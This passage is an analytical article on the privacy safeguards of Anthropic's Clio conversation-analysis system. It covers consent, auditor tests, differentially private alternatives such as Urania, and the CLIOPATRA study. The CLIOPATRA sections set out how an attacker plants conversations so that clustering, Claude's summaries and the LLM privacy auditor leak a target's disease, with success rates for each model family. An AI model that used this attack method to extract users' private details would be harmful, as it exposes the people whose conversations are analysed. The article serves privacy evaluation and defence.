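A system that finds spammers by topic and behavior could also find dissidents. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse Clio to interfere with privacy or civil liberties. As safeguards, they cite strict access controls, limits on how much data Clio collects, and retention policies. They also cite the absence of geographic analysis, but that safeguard weakened in 2025, when the Economic Index included regional figures.

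They also argue that clustering and summarizing text were already common techniques, so the question is whether applying them to chatbot conversations is justified. This is a reasonable defense of publishing the method, but a weaker defense of Anthropic's own use, since the company has the conversations, which most people with the same software lack.

While developing Clio, Anthropic consulted experts on privacy, safety and civil liberties, and the discussions included government access to data. Tamkin and colleagues say the feedback led them to expand their tests in other languages, explain the privacy mechanisms more clearly and identify research priorities. None of those changes limits what a government could demand. Access controls restrict employees, but they don't prevent a court from ordering the company to hand over data. Safety runs could make such an order broader, because a government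 that would once have needed an account name could in principle ask for every account that had discussed a subject.

### Consent, retention and training

Anthropic says that its use of Clio is consistent with its terms and privacy policy. For research, Tamkin and colleagues cite the part of the policy that lets the company analyze "aggregated and anonymized" interactions. That phrase describes the output of a research run, but Claude has to read the raw conversations to summarize them. This is different from analyzing data that was already anonymous, though many users may not mind software doing it. The wording fits safety runs even less well because their results can be traced to accounts. For those runs, Anthropic relies more generally on its terms, policies and contracts.

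The Anthropic help page doesn't mention a way for users to opt out of the analysis. Organizations with zero retention agreements are excluded even from safety runs, but the page lists no similar exclusion for individuals. Tamkin and colleagues recognize that some users may find Clio invasive, and they respond mainly by being open about how it works and what it finds. People can use this information to decide whether to use Claude, but they can't use it without being part of the sample.

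Tamkin and colleagues refer to Anthropic's general policies on data retention. They don't give a separate retention period for the summaries Clio creates or for the records linking safety clusters to accounts.

In June 2025, the privacy passage in Anthropic's Clio announcement still included the statement that Claude models "are not trained on user conversations by default". Anthropic updated its consumer terms and privacy policy, including its rules on training, on 28 August 2025. By April 2026, it had removed the statement from the announcement and added a notice about the update. The technical paper still has the same statement in a footnote, so anyone who relies on the paper for Anthropic's training policy will get the 2024 version.

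## Whether Clio's published results can expose a user

Anthropic publishes results from research runs, so those results must not reveal what a particular person told Claude. In November 2024 the company tested this by having the privacy auditor score text at three points in the pipeline. Tamkin and colleagues report that about 10% of raw conversations contained private information (a score of 1 or 2 on the five-point scale), as did about 1.5% of Claude's summaries. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4, and none scored lower.

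The paper's text puts the test at 5,000 conversations, but its table of runs lists 25,000. The difference matters because the main result is about clusters, which are far fewer than conversations. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, as in the paper's cost estimate, 5,000 conversations would produce about 50 descriptions and 25,000 would produce about 250. Finding no private information is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% if there were 50 descriptions, and up to about 1.2% if there were 250.

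Anthropic also tested the auditor on 1,237 cluster descriptions: 607 harmless ones from a real run, and 630 that staff and models had edited to include invented private details, such as names and addresses. The auditor sorted 98% of them correctly. That error rate is low, but still makes the 1.5% figure for summaries hard to interpret. An auditor that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless summaries would produce a similar figure even if none contained private information.

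The auditor is also Clio's last privacy layer, so a kind of leak it doesn't detect would get through both the pipeline and the test. The test covered only ordinary conversations, with nobody trying to extract anything.

### What a mathematical guarantee would add

Tamkin and colleagues relied on tests because they found differential privacy hard to apply to free text. Its definition compares two sets of conversations, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. For any set S of possible published results, a system M must satisfy:

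Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε = 0.04, adding one person's conversation makes any result at most about 4% more likely. With ε = 1, it can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely, and with ε = 5, up to 148 times as likely. The guarantee holds whatever an attacker already knows.

Systems usually achieve this by adding random noise, which works for counts because 1,003 is nearly as useful as 1,000. But one unusual conversation could put a disease or a company's name into a written description, and noise can't change a name slightly and leave it useful, as it can with a number.

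Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, avoided this by turning the text into keyword counts first. Their system, built at Google, clusters conversations with a noisy version of k-means and drops clusters whose noisy size is too small. A language model then picks up to five keywords, from a list of about 200, for each conversation in a sample from each remaining cluster. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the cluster's description from the most frequent keywords without seeing any conversation. The privacy guarantee therefore doesn't depend on a model following an instruction to leave out private details.

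The descriptions get much vaguer, though. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on the public dataset LMSYS-Chat-1M. At the loosest privacy setting, Urania captured 72% of the copy's topics. At the strictest, it captured 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. In one conversation, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The copy put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

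Even the strictest setting was not very strict. Its total privacy budget was ε = 5, with 2 for the clustering and 1 each for the keyword counts, the cluster sizes and the keyword list. This limits the worst-case leakage, and the actual leakage may be far smaller. The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person, so the effective ε could be ten times as large for someone with ten conversations in the data.

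Liu and colleagues also tried to detect whether a dataset of 100 synthetic conversations included one about a sensitive medical topic. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, their detector scored 0.58 against the copy of Clio and 0.53 against Urania. Both scores are close to guessing, so the difference between them is weak evidence that Urania is safer in practice. The low score against Clio is also weak evidence that Clio is safe, because the detector was simple.

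Differential privacy distorts results less in large datasets, because the noise stays the same size while the counts grow. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to create or edit images. It reports roughly 800 clusters and a total privacy budget of at most 0.04 for its aggregate statistics. Many of those statistics come from yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user asked to remove an object, and these suit noisy counting better than open-ended descriptions do.

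*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) relies even less on free text. It sorts conversations into a table of categories and releases an artificial table with similar statistics. On WildChat, its answers to factual questions about the data were on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than those of the strongest earlier private method. But analysts have to write their questions beforehand, which makes the method less suited to open-ended exploration.

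### An attack with planted conversations

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests what happens when someone tries to defeat Clio's privacy layers. It came out in March 2026, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later accepted it. Kairouz, who works at Google, also co-wrote *Urania*.

The researchers attacked a local copy of Clio, built from the published prompts, rather than Anthropic's live system. They wrote 100 synthetic medical chats to serve as targets, each mentioning a patient's age, sex, symptoms and disease. For each target, they ran the copy on that chat, 1,000 WildChat conversations and a batch of conversations planted by the attacker.

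The attacker wants to learn a patient's disease and already knows the patient's age, sex and one symptom. They also have a list of possible diseases, know the minimum cluster size, and can read the published descriptions. They plant conversations, hoping these will be grouped with the target conversation and bring the disease into the cluster's description. If the minimum is 50 conversations, 49 planted ones and the target are enough to meet it, even though the cluster contains only one real user.

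Clio also requires a minimum number of accounts. Annamalai and colleagues assume that the attacker can open the accounts needed, and their pseudocode for Clio checks only the number of conversations.

In the most cautious version of the attack, the attacker names a disease only when a cluster description clearly matches the target. The results depended heavily on which models ran the copy:

| Models running the copy of Clio | Targets for which the attacker named a disease | Share of those answers that were correct |
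|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The study's headline result, up to 65% of chats with nearly perfect precision, comes from Qwen, a family of open models made by Alibaba. Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for Claude, so the 17% result is more relevant to Clio. But the copy that produced that result still differed from the 2024 system, because the researchers used Sonnet 4.5 to describe the clusters after Anthropic had retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

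Every answer the attacker gave against the Claude copy was correct. A model guessing from age, sex and one symptom was right on only 23.5% of those same targets, so the attacker's results are unlikely to be luck. The guessing model got 22% of all targets right, compared with the attacker's 17%, but with no indication of which guesses were right.

The attack got past the summary stage partly because the summaries contained the information the attacker needed. Claude 3 Haiku left the disease in 49 of the 100 summaries and the patient's sex in 53. This doesn't contradict the 1.5% figure from 2024, because the auditor scores whether text identifies someone, and "a man with lung cancer" doesn't. But an attacker who already has a particular man in mind only needs to learn the disease from the summary.

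The final audit failed for the same reason. In a separate test where the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack extracted the disease from 163 clusters across the four model families. The auditor flagged none of them and gave more than half a score of 5. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor for all of them made no difference.

Larger datasets protected users much better. When the attacker knew five symptoms and Claude ran the copy, the attack extracted the disease for 26% of targets among 1,000 WildChat chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The last figure comes from only two of 100 targets, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 7%. The answers the attack gave were still always correct, and Annamalai and colleagues consider even a handful of extractions made with certainty a serious breach.

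They also ran the attack on a simplified version of Urania with very loose privacy budgets. At ε = 25, the share of correct answers fell from 100% to 48% with Claude models, because the noise sometimes put the wrong disease into a description. At ε = 50, the share was 65%. Differential privacy weakened the attack even at settings too loose to guarantee much privacy, but it didn't make the attack useless.

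### What outside researchers received in 2026

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk but questioned whether the attack was feasible. Anthropic was considering mitigations, including better filtering of sensitive details and tighter limits on access to the system.

The research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR received only cluster names, descriptions and counts, and had no direct access to Clio. In August 2026, Anthropic published the same results for anyone to download. Its contracts with the groups let it review their work only for user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policy, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The groups could publish findings that made Anthropic look bad, but they were not fully independent, because Anthropic picked groups it already knew, paid for the runs and had the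 final say on which clusters to share.

Anthropic's staff read every cluster before releasing it. For METR, they redacted or removed 1.8% of the clusters, covering 2.96% of conversations, similar to the rates for the other two groups. METR's sample also came only from people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

Anthropic also wrote a threat model, a document setting out which harms it wants to prevent and what an attacker can do. It lists four harms:

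- linking a person to their use of Claude
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
- learning something about a small, recognizable group
- linking an organization to a non-public activity

Anthropic gives a serious medical condition as its example of a sensitive fact, so the company would consider it a privacy violation if an attack of the kind Annamalai and colleagues describe succeeded.

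The imagined attacker is competent and motivated, has the best available AI models, and knows how Clio works. But the attacker uses only published results and publicly available information. Annamalai and colleagues assume the attacker knows slightly more, such as a symptom the target's friend mentioned.

Clio hides categories that are too small, but a reader can sometimes work them out. If a cluster has 100 conversations, and the results show 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium, the remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic counts weaknesses like this as violations only if they lead to one of the four harms.

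Anthropic gave the clusters and an earlier version of the threat model to privacy researchers at Imperial College London. The researchers had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more, to identify users or otherwise violate the threat model. They did neither, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic doesn't consider this a violation, since many unrelated people use the project. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and make descriptions less likely to copy such phrases.

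The audit is good evidence that a skilled reader can't easily identify people from these particular clusters. It couldn't test planting, because the auditors started from finished results.

### Whether planting would work on a real study

Anthropic says that planting conversations is possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain. One reason it gives is that it announces the sampling period only after a study, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant them or what question Claude would answer about them.

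Annamalai and colleagues reply that the researchers running a study, or people they talk to, may know its design in advance. Anthropic considers the risk of a malicious researcher, but says it reviews every study closely and tries the questions on WildChat first. Those checks could catch a malicious question, but not an innocent question combined with planted conversations, because the planted conversations wouldn't be in WildChat. The threat model discusses planting and malicious researchers separately, but not a malicious researcher who also plants conversations.

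Random sampling is a much stronger defense. Suppose a study samples 250,000 of 100 million conversations, or 0.25%. To get an average of 49 planted conversations into the sample, the attacker would have to plant 49 / 0.0025 = 19,600. The target's conversation would have only a 0.25% chance of being in the sample, however many the attacker planted. If the attack then worked 2% of the time, as it did among 100,000 chats, the overall chance of success would be about 1 in 20,000.

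Going after more people doesn't help much. The attacker would need 400 targets and about 7.8 million planted conversations to have one target in the sample on average. The odds improve if the target discusses the same illness in many conversations, or if the study is larger. If the study sampled a million of the same 100 million conversations, the attacker would need only 4,900 planted conversations for one target, who would have a 1% chance of being included.

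Citing an Anthropic threat report, Annamalai and colleagues point out that malicious actors already send AI companies huge numbers of messages. An attacker could therefore plausibly create 19,600 conversations. But thousands of similar medical questions from many accounts would also resemble the coordinated spam that Clio has caught in safety runs, and Anthropic might remove the accounts before the study.

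Human review is harder to assess. Annamalai and colleagues designed a version of the attack whose cluster descriptions look harmless, and with Claude models it worked on 25% of targets, compared with 26% for the plain version. They didn't show the descriptions to human reviewers, so nobody knows how many would have passed. Reviewers who have read the study might also recognize the trick.

The two sides also disagree about motive. Annamalai and colleagues argue that wider access and public results give more people a reason to try the attack. That is true in general, but odds of 1 in 20,000 are poor for an attacker who wants one particular person's secret. The calculation mostly supports Anthropic's view that the attack is impractical against a chosen person in a large study. The protection comes mainly from sampling and scale, however, because Annamalai and colleagues showed that the summary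 instructions, the minimum cluster size and the auditor can all fail at once. A small study of a narrow population would have much less of that protection.

Anthropic could test this directly by letting auditors plant conversations before a real study, with the auditors' own accounts as the targets.

### Groups and fixed labels

Published results can also harm people without identifying any of them. Suppose a report showed that speakers of one language in one US state were unusually likely to ask Claude how to avoid deportation. Nobody could tell which speakers had asked, but officials might become suspicious of them all. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which they call a group privacy violation.

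Minimum cluster sizes don't prevent Clio's published results from revealing information about a large community, because such a community easily exceeds them. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this either, since it hides the effect of one conversation but is designed to preserve patterns shared by thousands. Anthropic's threat model covers groups small enough to expose their members, such as one local religious congregation. For larger groups, it leaves the problem to whoever designs and approves the study.

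OpenAI avoids some of Clio's risks by not publishing free text. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI's system removes personal details from ChatGPT conversations, sorts them with five classifiers that use fixed labels, and releases only results that combine at least 100 users. A fixed label such as "health advice" cannot contain a patient's disease or a company's password.

Counts can still expose a user. An attacker who controlled 99 of the 100 users in a group and knew their labels could subtract those labels from the total to find the remaining user's label. Annamalai and colleagues outline this kind of attack but haven't tried it on OpenAI's system. It would usually reveal only a broad category, though a system with hundreds of labels could have some that are rare and sensitive. Fixed labels also make it easier to add differential privacy, because the results are already counts.
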